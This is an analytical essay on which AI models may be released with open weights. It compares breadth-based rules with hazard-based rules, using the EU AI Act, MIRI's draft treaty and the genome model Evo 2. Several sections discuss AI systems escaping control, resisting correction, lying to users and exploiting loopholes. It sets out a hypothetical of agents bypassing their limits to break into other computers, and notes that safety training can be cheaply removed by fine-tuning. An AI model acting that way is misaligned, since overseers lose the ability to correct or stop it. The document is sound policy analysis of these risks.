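# Generality-based and hazard-based criteria for deciding which AI models may be released openly

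## What is open release, and what are the two ways of limiting it?

Open-weight release is the publication of an AI model's trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models by July 2025, very few of which raise concern. Governments and researchers want to limit the release of a small number of models, and the rules they have written or proposed identify those models in one of two ways. A generality-based criterion restricts a model because it can do a wide range of tasks, or because of a proxy for breadth such as the amount of computation used to train it. A hazard-based criterion restricts a model because it could help cause serious harm in a named field, such as biology, even if it can do little else.

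Generality-based and hazard-based criteria often give the same answer for a large chatbot, but they differ over narrow models, which developers build for one kind of task or data. A model of DNA sequences cannot draft a letter or fix a spreadsheet, so no test of generality would cover it, yet a malicious user might seriously misuse it. The choice of criterion can therefore decide whether anyone examines such a model before its developers publish it.

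### What a developer publishes

Weights are the numbers a model uses to turn an input into an output. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's predictions, and the finished weights hold what the model has learned. Training is expensive, but anyone who has the weights gets the model's abilities without paying for it. The download for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), small enough to fit on a portable hard drive.

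People often call such releases "open source", which overstates how open they are. A fully open-source release would also include the training code and training data, which an outsider needs to rebuild the model, and most developers withhold the data. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, that users of an open-weight model can adapt it extensively but cannot reproduce it from scratch. This is a serious gap for scientific transparency, but it matters much less for misuse, because a person needs only the weights to use or repurpose a model. The developer therefore loses control of the model as soon as it publishes the weights, whatever else it releases or withholds.

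The usual alternative to open release is to keep the weights on the company's own servers and let people send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API). The company can then see what users ask, refuse some requests, slow or close an account, and withdraw the model altogether. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, the technical summary published with the weights, gives examples of such controls on competitors' models. Moonshot ran several models on its in-house set of 80 coding tasks, some of which involve cybersecurity. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 switched to a fallback on 13 tasks and refused one more, while 10 tasks triggered the cyber guard on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A company can run checks like these on its servers, outside the model, where users cannot reach them, but someone running a downloaded model does not have to go through them.

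Hosting does not make a model safe. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models (train them a little further on new examples), which can also override the safeguards. Outsiders can also break into a company and steal the weights. But a host that discovers a problem can do something about it.

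### Why nobody can recall or monitor a release

If a developer publishes a model and learns a month later that it gives real help to people planning an attack, the developer can delete its own copy from the repository, but copies that others have already downloaded will still work and can be passed on. A company can release a closed model openly at any time but cannot reverse that release, and Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as one of the defining features of managing open-weight risk.

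The developer of an open-weight model may not learn of a problem with it, because the model runs on the user's machine and sends nothing back. Developers can try to build in a watermark (a statistical signature in the model's output) or a fingerprint that links a modified copy to its origin, but both are harder to maintain once users control the weights. Otherwise, developers have only indirect evidence, such as patterns of abuse on comparable hosted models and technical checks on modified versions that people post publicly. A host can correct a flaw for all its users at once, whereas a corrected open-weight model helps only those who choose to switch to it.

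Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users who have the weights can undo this training by changing them. According to Tse and colleagues, training on a small number of harmful examples is enough, and an attacker can prompt the model to write those examples. People without the skill to do this themselves can download an altered version that a skilled team has posted.

Licences do not reliably prevent misuse either. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, a use that Meta's licence expressly prohibited.

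The hardware needed to run a model remains a practical obstacle to misuse, especially for the largest models. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports that even the most compact version of Ergo, an Amazon model with 1.1 trillion parameters, needs at least four of NVIDIA's GB300 processors. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse of the biggest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Narrow models are often much smaller, which makes hardware less of an obstacle.

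For these reasons, the decision has to be made before publication. Z.AI took this approach with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Citing dual-use risks, it first gave access to vetted security partners, then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

### Training compute and marginal risk

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a language model, a common rule of thumb puts it at about six operations for each parameter and each token of training text, a token being a word or a piece of one. Take a model with 10 billion parameters and a training text of one trillion tokens:

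6 × 10,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 6 × 10²² FLOP

Doubling both the parameters and the text quadruples the total training compute. This calculation counts only the parameters the model uses on each token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion per token, so an estimate based on all 2.8 trillion would be about 27 times too high.

Regulators like training compute as a measure because a developer can calculate it before the model is finished, and because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable generally. But it doesn't reflect the subject matter of the training data, so an operation used to train on DNA sequences counts the same as one used to train on film reviews.

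Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models, tools and publications. If a new model can only do what cheap, accessible models already do, publishing it changes little, even if those abilities are harmful. Few people dispute the idea, but Tse and colleagues report that most current tests still do not systematically compare a model with what is already available.

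The concept can also be misleading, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each raise the yearly chance of some disaster by half a percentage point, each looks tolerable compared with the last, but together they add five points.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Tse and colleagues would base the effort spent on evaluation on how a model compares with the best closed models, with audits and close monitoring for a release that surpasses them and light measures for one well below them. This makes sense for the general-purpose models they have in mind, but it would be misleading for a genome model, which is far below the best chatbots at nearly everything but might still exceed every other tool in its own field.

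### Hazard, risk and the two criteria

A hazard is a potential to cause harm, and risk is that potential weighted by how likely the harm is. A bottle of strong acid is the same hazard in a locked cabinet as on a playground, but the risk is much higher on the playground.

Tse and colleagues split the risk of a model into four factors: what the model enables, who might misuse it, the setting in which people run it, and how well society can absorb the damage. Only the first, the hazard, is a property of the model. A hazard-based criterion therefore measures only part of the risk, and a critic can fairly object that it might restrict a model nobody is likely to misuse. This objection is stronger for hosted models than for open ones. A host can lower the risk by choosing its users and monitoring them, but the developer of an open-weight model can do neither after release. Hazard is then the main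 factor left for the developer to control, so it is a better guide to risk for open models than for hosted ones, though still an incomplete one.

The generality-based criterion depends on how many distinct things a model can do competently, which is also how the European Union's AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model". Under this criterion, breadth is itself a reason for caution, because a model with more uses also has more misuses, and nobody can list them all in advance.

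Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of model.

| | Serious misuse hazard | No serious misuse hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **General** | Kimi K3: both criteria restrict it | Llama 3.1 405B: only the generality-based criterion restricts it |
| **Narrow** | Evo 2: only the hazard-based criterion restricts it | GraphCast: neither criterion restricts it |

Neither criterion gives a reason to hold back GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather forecasting model. Both give a reason to hold back Kimi K3, though its classification as hazardous is less certain because it is inferred from the model's skill with software. Moonshot reports that K3 scores 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 88.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The ability to work through a large body of code is useful to attackers as well as defenders.

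The two criteria give different results for the remaining two models. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, is very large and can attempt almost any task with text, so a rule based on breadth or compute would catch it. By the standards of late 2026 it is a mediocre assistant, and the case that it would give serious help to a weapons-maker is weak. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, works only with DNA sequences. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data, which suggests that they took the hazard seriously. How much danger such tools pose is disputed, and the table records only potential danger.

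These disagreements differ in whether a mistake can be corrected. If a rule wrongly holds back a harmless general model, researchers, small companies and users of poorly served languages lose access to something useful, but the regulator can correct the mistake by allowing the release. If a rule wrongly lets through a hazardous narrow model, the regulator cannot undo the release. This is a reason to examine the lower left cell closely, but not to restrict everything in the bottom row, where models like GraphCast vastly outnumber the worrying ones.

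Much of the recent writing on open weights deliberately leaves out narrow models. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to general-purpose models whose abilities in risky fields approach the frontier. Özcan and colleagues concentrate on "advanced AI", by which they mean highly capable general-purpose models. Both propose careful hazard assessments, but neither applies them to narrow models.

### The debate in late 2026

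The leading open-weight models are general-purpose and mostly Chinese. The best-known is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI called the first open model in the three-trillion-parameter class. In its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot conceded that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Western companies have released competing models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported the French company's release in October, and Amazon has since released Ergo. Amazon says Ergo ranks first among American open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks it used, though Mint notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3, beats it on three.

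In July 2026, amid reports that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, 25 companies and other organisations signed an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories, who included Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Mistral, accept that developers cannot control weights once released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they deny that prohibition is the right response. They argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, and OpenAI, Google and Amazon had joined, according to Microsoft's web copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

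Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the company as alone in defending a business model that OpenAI and Google also depend on. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered in a post on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubted that wide access favours defenders, especially in biology, where an attack might be quick to prepare and a defence could take years.

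In mid-October 2026, the United States still had no blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a policy of procurement bans, technical countermeasures and support for domestic competitors.

Amodei and the signatories disagree mainly about timing. A standard of demonstrated harm works tolerably well for products a manufacturer can recall. Open weights can't be recalled, so the harm may be demonstrated only after it is too late to act, and Amodei wants tests before release to get the evidence earlier. It is less clear which models would have to be tested. Axios reported that he had called "less capable" open models a public good, but he wrote that about models without "dangerous capabilities". A small genome model could be less capable than any chatbot and still have a dangerous capability.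 Amodei moves between the two ideas. He wants the tests to look for biological danger, yet he welcomes industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, including those from startups and from academic groups, which build many of the narrow biological models.

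## Is the restriction meant to stop misuse or loss of control?

A limit on how capable a model may be addresses the fear of loss of control, while a limit on the harm it could help someone do addresses the fear of misuse. Misuse means that someone uses a model to cause harm on purpose. Loss of control means that an AI system acts harmfully against the intentions of the people running it and resists correction. Most proposals mention both fears but usually rely mainly on one, and the case for restricting a narrow model depends heavily on which one.

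### The argument from misuse

The argument for holding back a model because of misuse has three premises:

1. Some people want to cause mass harm but lack an ability they would need.
2. The model supplies that ability, or makes it much easier to get.
3. Once the weights are public, nobody can keep them from those people.

If all three are true of a model, publishing it makes a disaster more likely, even if it can do little else. The attacker already has the intention and can do the planning, so the model only has to supply what the attacker lacks. This leads to a hazard-based criterion, under which a regulator should look at what the model adds in a dangerous field and can largely ignore how many other fields it covers.

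The second premise is the hardest to establish. A model that helps design a molecule is of little use to someone who cannot make it, and many scientific tools require expertise to use. Tse and colleagues therefore focus mainly on "bottleneck capabilities", the abilities that most determine whether a harm can happen at all. Most narrow models do not provide these abilities.

Breadth can also add to misuse. A chatbot might talk a beginner through steps that a specialist biology tool leaves to the user, but a good test of the chatbot for biological hazard should detect this. Beyond what such tests cover, breadth matters to the misuse argument only as a sign of misuses nobody has thought of.

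### The argument from loss of control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published a draft treaty on this ground. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, count misuse among the serious risks, including the development of new biological weapons, but think humanity could probably survive it. They worry more about AI systems that "don't remain passive tools". Their argument comes down to three premises:

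1. Developers cannot reliably give an AI system the goals they intend.
2. A system with the wrong goals could do irreversible damage if it could plan, act without supervision and get round the people trying to stop it.
3. Companies are trying to build systems that can do all of this.

In support of the first claim, Scher and colleagues point out that engineers don't write a model's behaviour by hand. An automated process sets billions of weights, and nobody can adjust them to install a particular goal. Current models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' efforts. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is to end in catastrophe. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming that someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every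 task.

The second premise is what exempts narrow models. To resist being switched off, a system has to cope with whatever people try, which might involve computer security, persuasion or money. The draft treaty defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A model that takes in a protein sequence, returns a predicted structure and stops falls far short of that definition, even if it predicts structures better than any biologist. The argument therefore leads to a generality-based criterion, usually with autonomy added.

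A model may not need broad abilities to contribute to a loss of control, though. A computer worm has one skill, copying itself from machine to machine, and it can still spread far beyond its author's control. A narrow but autonomous hacking system might do the same. A narrow model with no agency could also increase the damage done by a general agent. The agent could download a published genome model, for example, as easily as a person could, and use it as a tool in its own plans.

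### Proposals that spare narrow tools

The most detailed attempt to write the loss-of-control argument into rules is by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that the worst danger comes from systems that combine strong autonomy, strong generality and strong intelligence. Aguirre defines a system as strongly autonomous if it can perform, or can easily be made to perform, long tasks with real consequences and little oversight. Strong generality means a wide scope, including tasks the system wasn't specifically trained for. Strong intelligence means expert-level performance at whatever the system does best.

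Aguirre's tiers depend on how many of the three properties a system has. The examples below follow from his own ratings.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Examples | Needed before training | Needed before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | AlphaFold, GPT-4, self-driving cars | Nothing | Depends on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | MuZero, a game-playing system | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
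| RT-3 | Strong in all three | None when he wrote | Approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, and an off-switch nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Over 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | None when he wrote | Prohibited | Prohibited |

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, is in the same tier as GPT-4, AlphaFold because it is expert but narrow and GPT-4 because it is general but not expert. The RT-3 requirements would in effect rule out open release, because anyone with the weights can remove any off-switch the developer builds in.

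Aguirre also wants strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm whether or not it was at fault, for systems that combine all three properties. Several "safe harbours" would exempt a developer. One is for narrow AI, defined as "having a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks and operations". Another is for passive AI, which must be "very limited in its ability even under modest modification to take actions". The developer has to show that its system qualifies, and an agency or an accredited auditor has to approve the case. A developer that stays well below the compute caps needs only credible figures for the compute used to train and run the model.

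The words "even under modest modification" matter a great deal for open-weight models because users can add autonomy after release, by connecting a model to tools and running it in a loop. Connecting AlphaFold to the same tools would not make it general, though. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an autonomous one. For open-weight models, the test of three properties is therefore close to a test of two, generality and intelligence.

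In another footnote, Aguirre departs from his own scheme by writing that an expert virology system, "even if narrow and passive, should probably go in a higher tier". He rejects any exemption for open-weight models and tells assessors to assume that "guardrails that can be removed will be removed". He also wants strong restrictions on the public release of powerful tools, like those on details of nuclear and explosive technology. His reason here is misuse. He uses the autonomy-generality-intelligence test to decide what developers may build, but considers hazard when deciding what they may publish.

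MIRI's draft agreement sets its limits by training compute. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require its approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute goes into it, but they say nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They call their numbers best guesses, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as an example of such an agreement.

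Narrow models escape these limits in three ways. The first is size. Aguirre puts the training compute of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that of AlphaFold at one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's:

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 100,000 = 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is one-fiftieth of the level at which the coalition would start monitoring. For larger narrow models, Article IV lets the coalition's technical body grant exemptions for medical technology, self-driving cars, safety testing and "other activities deemed safe by the Director-General". An exemption can permit a supervised training run above the ban threshold, though the United States and China could each veto it. Article VIII, which restricts research, exempts work on specific applications "that does not advance general cognitive capabilities toward ASI levels" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Such work, for example drug discovery, is "permitted and encouraged".

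These exemptions make sense for preventing superintelligence, but they provide little protection against the misuse of biology. Article VIII covers research that makes AI more generally capable, which a project to design toxic proteins might not do. Article IV does not say what makes an activity safe. Inspectors could pause a large training run that showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", which might stop a large genome model, but they would never review a small one. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would also reduce misuse, which is probably true for general models.

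### A framework that leaves loss of control out

The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI covers misuse and accidents but omits loss of control, because they find "no substantial evidence that open-weight release exacerbates" loss of control or systemic risks "relative to proprietary release". They promise to add loss of control if evidence appears. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, lists loss of control as a systemic risk.

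They claim only that nobody has shown the danger of losing control of an AI system to be greater when its weights are public. They do not deny that developers could lose control of one. They also keep a red line for loss of control, taken from a companion framework, and would suspend the release of any model that crossed it. In practice, the omission affects which risks a developer studies more than it affects which releases the developer must stop.

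Nobody can shut down or monitor every released copy of a model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a proposal from the SAFE AI Foundation, make this the main reason for keeping the most capable systems off the open market. The number of copies can be large. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports more than three million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released openly in August 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers who build on an open-weight model inherit any ability it has to evade monitoring.

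This objection is too broad, because whoever runs a copy can normally switch it off. Open release does mean that no one can shut down every copy centrally, which matters in two situations. In one, the person running the copy does not want to stop it, which is close to ordinary misuse. In the other, an autonomous system has spread to machines its operator does not control. Open weights make such spread easier because an agent can download them from a public website, rather than having to get them off a company's guarded servers. The agent would still need hardware to run on, which is scarce and expensive for the largest models.

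The lack of evidence of loss of control in open-weight models is also weak reassurance. Developers cannot see what happens to downloaded copies, as Tse and colleagues accept, so a copy could escape its user's control without the developer hearing of it. Open models have also trailed the best closed ones (by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*), so the first signs of loss of control would probably appear in closed models. Anyone who waits for evidence specific to open weights may get it only after the model that provides it has been released.

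Openness could also reduce the danger. Some research into how models work internally, and into making them follow human intentions, requires direct access to the weights, which closed developers rarely give outside researchers. Nobody has measured whether this benefit outweighs losing the ability to shut a model down centrally. Tse and colleagues are right that the evidence does not show open release to be worse than closed release, but it also does not show that they are equally safe.

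### What an escape by a closed model would show

A case in which a company lost control of closed models would not settle this question. Suppose a company were testing a group of AI agents on its own servers, with their weights unpublished, and the agents bypassed their limits and broke into another company's computers without being asked to.

Such a case would support the concern about general, autonomous systems. The agents would have had to plan a long task, get around their restrictions and gain access to unfamiliar systems, none of which a protein model could do. The concern would apply even if the agents were not seeking power. Scher and colleagues think that AI could cause even human extinction as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

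But it would not show that openness adds to the danger, because nobody outside the company would have had the weights. It would be better evidence about the value of central control. The company could shut its agents down at once if it noticed what they were doing, but it might not notice if it monitored them badly.

### What this means for a rule about release

Aguirre and MIRI direct their main restrictions at training and running powerful systems, whoever holds the weights. They worry about publication partly because a model can't be controlled afterward. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed their 10²⁴ FLOP limit by mid-2025, and they accept that a treaty could not stop people from using those with public weights. The treaty could only stop people from greatly improving these models, by banning further training runs above 10²³ FLOP.

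That limit would not stop misuse, because making a released model answer dangerous questions takes far less computing than the limit allows. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. MIRI's lowest threshold is 10²² FLOP, which would take 16 NVIDIA H100 chips about a week to reach. Those chips together cost around $500,000 in 2025. A compute limit can therefore slow a released model's progress towards superintelligence, but protection against misuse has to come before release.

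An exemption for narrow tools that makes sense in a ban on building superintelligence can be a mistake in a rule about publishing weights. Toh and Jain avoid the problem by scoring a system separately on capability, autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. The highest score decides the tier. A genome-design model that only answers direct prompts would score zero for autonomy, but its field could still put it in the top tier, where developers are not allowed to publish the weights. Toh and Jain say that a specialised system for biological design should rank above a general-purpose system "of equivalent capability", but it is hard to compare the capability of a system that writes DNA with that of one that writes essays.

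## How does the law decide that a model is general-purpose?

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest example of a law that classifies AI models by breadth. Since August 2025 it has placed duties on any company that puts a "general-purpose AI model" on the EU market, including companies based outside the EU. Danger is not part of the definition of the term in Article 3(63).

### The definition in Article 3(63)

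The core of the definition is that a model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The word "competently" excludes a model that attempts any task but does most of them badly. "Distinct" excludes a model that does one task on many kinds of input, such as a program that transcribes speech in dozens of languages.

Other people must also be able to build the model into "a variety of downstream systems or applications", meaning products that rely on it. A language model, for example, can be part of a search engine, a tutoring service or a customer helpline.

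The definition mentions training on a large amount of data by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting missing or upcoming pieces of its data, not from labels that people have added. The words "including where" introduce this phrase, so it describes a typical case, and a model trained in another way could still qualify.

A model can count as general-purpose however it is distributed. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is placed on the market when it first becomes available in the EU, whether through an API, a cloud service or a download. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping, but only until the developer places them on the market, including by offering them for download.

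Article 3(63) contains no numbers, so a developer cannot tell from it how much generality is "significant". The only figure is in Recital 98, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles of an EU law. According to this recital, models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, "should be considered to display significant generality". The recital does not define how much data counts as large.

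### The Commission's test of compute and output

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. In April 2025 the office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed filling the gap by presuming that a model is general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²² FLOP and it can generate text or images. A developer could rebut the presumption with evidence that the model is narrow.

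The AI Office considered benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, but judged them "still too immature" to classify models reliably. It also wanted a criterion that small developers could check for themselves. Training compute met that need and combined the two quantities in Recital 98 into one number. The office conceded that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

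The European Commission published the final version in July 2025 as *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It raised the threshold tenfold, to 10²³ FLOP, and changed the list of outputs. A model now meets the criterion if it exceeds the threshold and can generate either language, as text or speech, or images or video from text. The Commission calls this an "indicative criterion", which can be overridden in either direction if a model turns out to be narrower or broader than the criterion suggests.

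The Commission explained in a footnote why it raised the threshold. Academic groups and research non-profits had trained several of the models used to set the original figure only for research, and the Commission decided that such models did not represent what the Act was meant to cover. It replaced them with eight widely used models of roughly a billion parameters, each trained with between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

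Two of the eight show how far the new test departs from Recital 98. The Commission left them unnamed and estimated their compute with the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token:

Model A: 6 × 3.8 billion parameters × 3.3 trillion tokens ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

Model C: 6 × 0.6 billion parameters × 36 trillion tokens ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP

Model A has well over a billion parameters but falls below the threshold. Model C has far fewer than a billion but exceeds it, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text as Model A. A regulator who counted parameters would have classified them the other way round.

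The Commission's guidelines describe how it will enforce the Act, but they do not bind developers or courts. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret Article 3(63).

### Why language, and what falls outside

The Commission chose language because a model that generates it can use it "to communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It accepted that image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but it included text-to-image and text-to-video models because users can ask them for almost any picture or scene, which makes them useful for many distinct tasks.

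The Commission illustrated the criterion with ten imaginary models. Each "no" in the last column is based on the assumption that the model is competent only at its named job.

| What the model does | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generates text after training on a broad range of writing | 10²⁴ | Yes | Likely |
| Generates text but cannot do a wide range of tasks | 10²² | No | No |
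| Transcribes speech | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Reads text aloud | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Increases the resolution of images | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Fills in damaged parts of images | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Plays chess or video games | 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Models weather or physical systems | 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Generates songs from prompts and lyrics | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Generates sound effects and some poor speech | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |

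Seven of the ten examples meet the criterion, but the Commission regards only one of those seven as general-purpose. The Commission picked the examples to illustrate exceptions, so they don't show how often the criterion fails. For the other six models that meet it, the result depends entirely on a judgement that the model's tasks are too few or too similar. The Commission gives no method for making this judgement, and says only that a precise list of tasks is not feasible and that each case needs its own assessment.

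The image examples also fit the final criterion poorly. The Commission counts a model that sharpens photographs as meeting the criterion, even though the model turns one picture into another and does not generate images from text. This example also appeared in the April draft, which covered all image generation, so the Commission may not have updated it. The conclusion about the model is the same either way.

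In April, the AI Office gave two further examples that the Commission later dropped. One was a model trained only on computer code, which the office thought might not count as general-purpose because coding is a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines treat code as a form of text and do not discuss a code-only model. The other was a speech model that did not meet the draft criterion but matched text models on benchmarks, and the office said it should count as general-purpose. That example became unnecessary once speech was added to the criterion's list of outputs. Developers therefore have no example of a model that fails the criterion but is still general-purpose, which the builders of a broad scientific model would need.

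### What the label means for an open release

A developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

Open release removes some of these duties. If the model qualifies as open-source, its developer does not have to prepare either kind of documentation or appoint a representative. The copyright policy and the training summary remain, because published weights reveal little about the data behind them. The exemption has three conditions:

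- The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model.
- The developer must not charge for the model, directly or indirectly.
- The weights must be public, along with information on the model's architecture and use.

Many licences that developers describe as open fail the first condition. The European Commission rules out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and licences that require a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. A developer may still sell optional support and check users' identities for security. Its licence may also forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, if the restriction is proportionate, so the developer of a biological model could prohibit weapons work without losing the exemption.

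The general-purpose label alone does not stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, and no permit is needed. The remaining duties concern copyright and transparency. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to recall a model from the market, though downloaded copies would remain in use.

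The exemption also does not cover a general-purpose model "with systemic risk", a higher tier that the Act presumes to start at 10²⁵ FLOP. Only developers of models in that tier must assess and reduce serious risks, such as threats to public safety. Developers of open models below it have lighter duties because a published model is considered already transparent. This would not be a good reason to relax the rules in a law meant to prevent misuse.

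People who modify a released model rarely acquire duties of their own. The Commission treats them as providers only if their modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, that threshold is over 3 × 10²³ FLOP, more than six of the Commission's eight reference models took to train from scratch. Removing a model's safety training, as in the Llama 2 experiment, takes far less.

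### Estimating Evo 2's compute

Evo 2, the Arc Institute's model of DNA, shows what the criterion does with a large scientific model. The largest version has about 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion tokens, each of which is a single letter of DNA:

6 × 40,000,000,000 × 9,300,000,000,000 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, who developed Evo 2, give almost the same figure, 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. Using their more exact count of 40.3 billion parameters in the formula gives that number. The match confirms the arithmetic more than the choice of formula, which comes from work on transformers, the design behind most language models. Evo 2 combines attention, the core operation of a transformer, with a different kind of layer. However, the Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the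 true value, and this one would have to be more than 20 times too high for Evo 2 to fall below the threshold.

Evo 2 therefore passes the compute test easily, with about as much training compute as a mid-sized language model. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the language model Qwen3-14B took about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Other biological models have used similar amounts. Brixi and colleagues estimate 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the protein model ESM 3 Large and 6 × 10²³ for xTrimo.

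The smaller version of Evo 2 is a closer case. Its developers call it the 7B model, but it has 6.5 billion parameters, and they trained it on 2.4 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 9.4 × 10²² FLOP, just under the threshold, but rounding the parameter count to 7 billion raises the estimate to 1.01 × 10²³, just over it.

The indicative criterion does not cover Evo 2, because the criterion also requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text. NVIDIA, which helped to build Evo 2, lists its output type as "Text" and its format as "DNA Sequence", so a very literal reader might claim that it qualifies. But the Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate and reason, and a string of the letters A, C, G and T doesn't do that for the user.

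Recital 98 supports classifying Evo 2 as general-purpose. The model has 40 times the number of parameters the recital mentions, and it learned by predicting the next letter of DNA across trillions of letters, which is self-supervision at scale. The recital does not mention language. The Commission added that requirement for a good reason, since the recital's wording would also cover a large enough weather model. But the exclusion of genome models rests on the Commission's interpretation, which no court is bound to follow, and the Court of Justice could interpret the recital differently.

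### Is a genome model general within biology?

A model that fails the criterion can still be general-purpose if it is broad and competent enough. Evo 2 is arguably such a model. Its developers write that they built it by "emphasizing generalist capabilities over task-specific optimization". Brixi and colleagues report that, without extra training for each task, the model could predict how mutations affect proteins, RNA and whole organisms. It could also predict which variants in human DNA are likely to cause disease. It generated sequences resembling the genome of a small bacterium and a yeast chromosome. Features the researchers found inside the model helped them locate genes in woolly mammoth DNA, which was not in the training data.

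Other researchers have used Evo 2 for purposes its developers did not build it for, which is relevant to the requirement of downstream variety. *Evo 2*, a 2026 Arc Institute post by the model's developers, written when the work appeared in *Nature*, describes studies of Alzheimer's risk and farm-animal genetics, and a compact model derived from Evo 2 that predicts how DNA folds in three dimensions.

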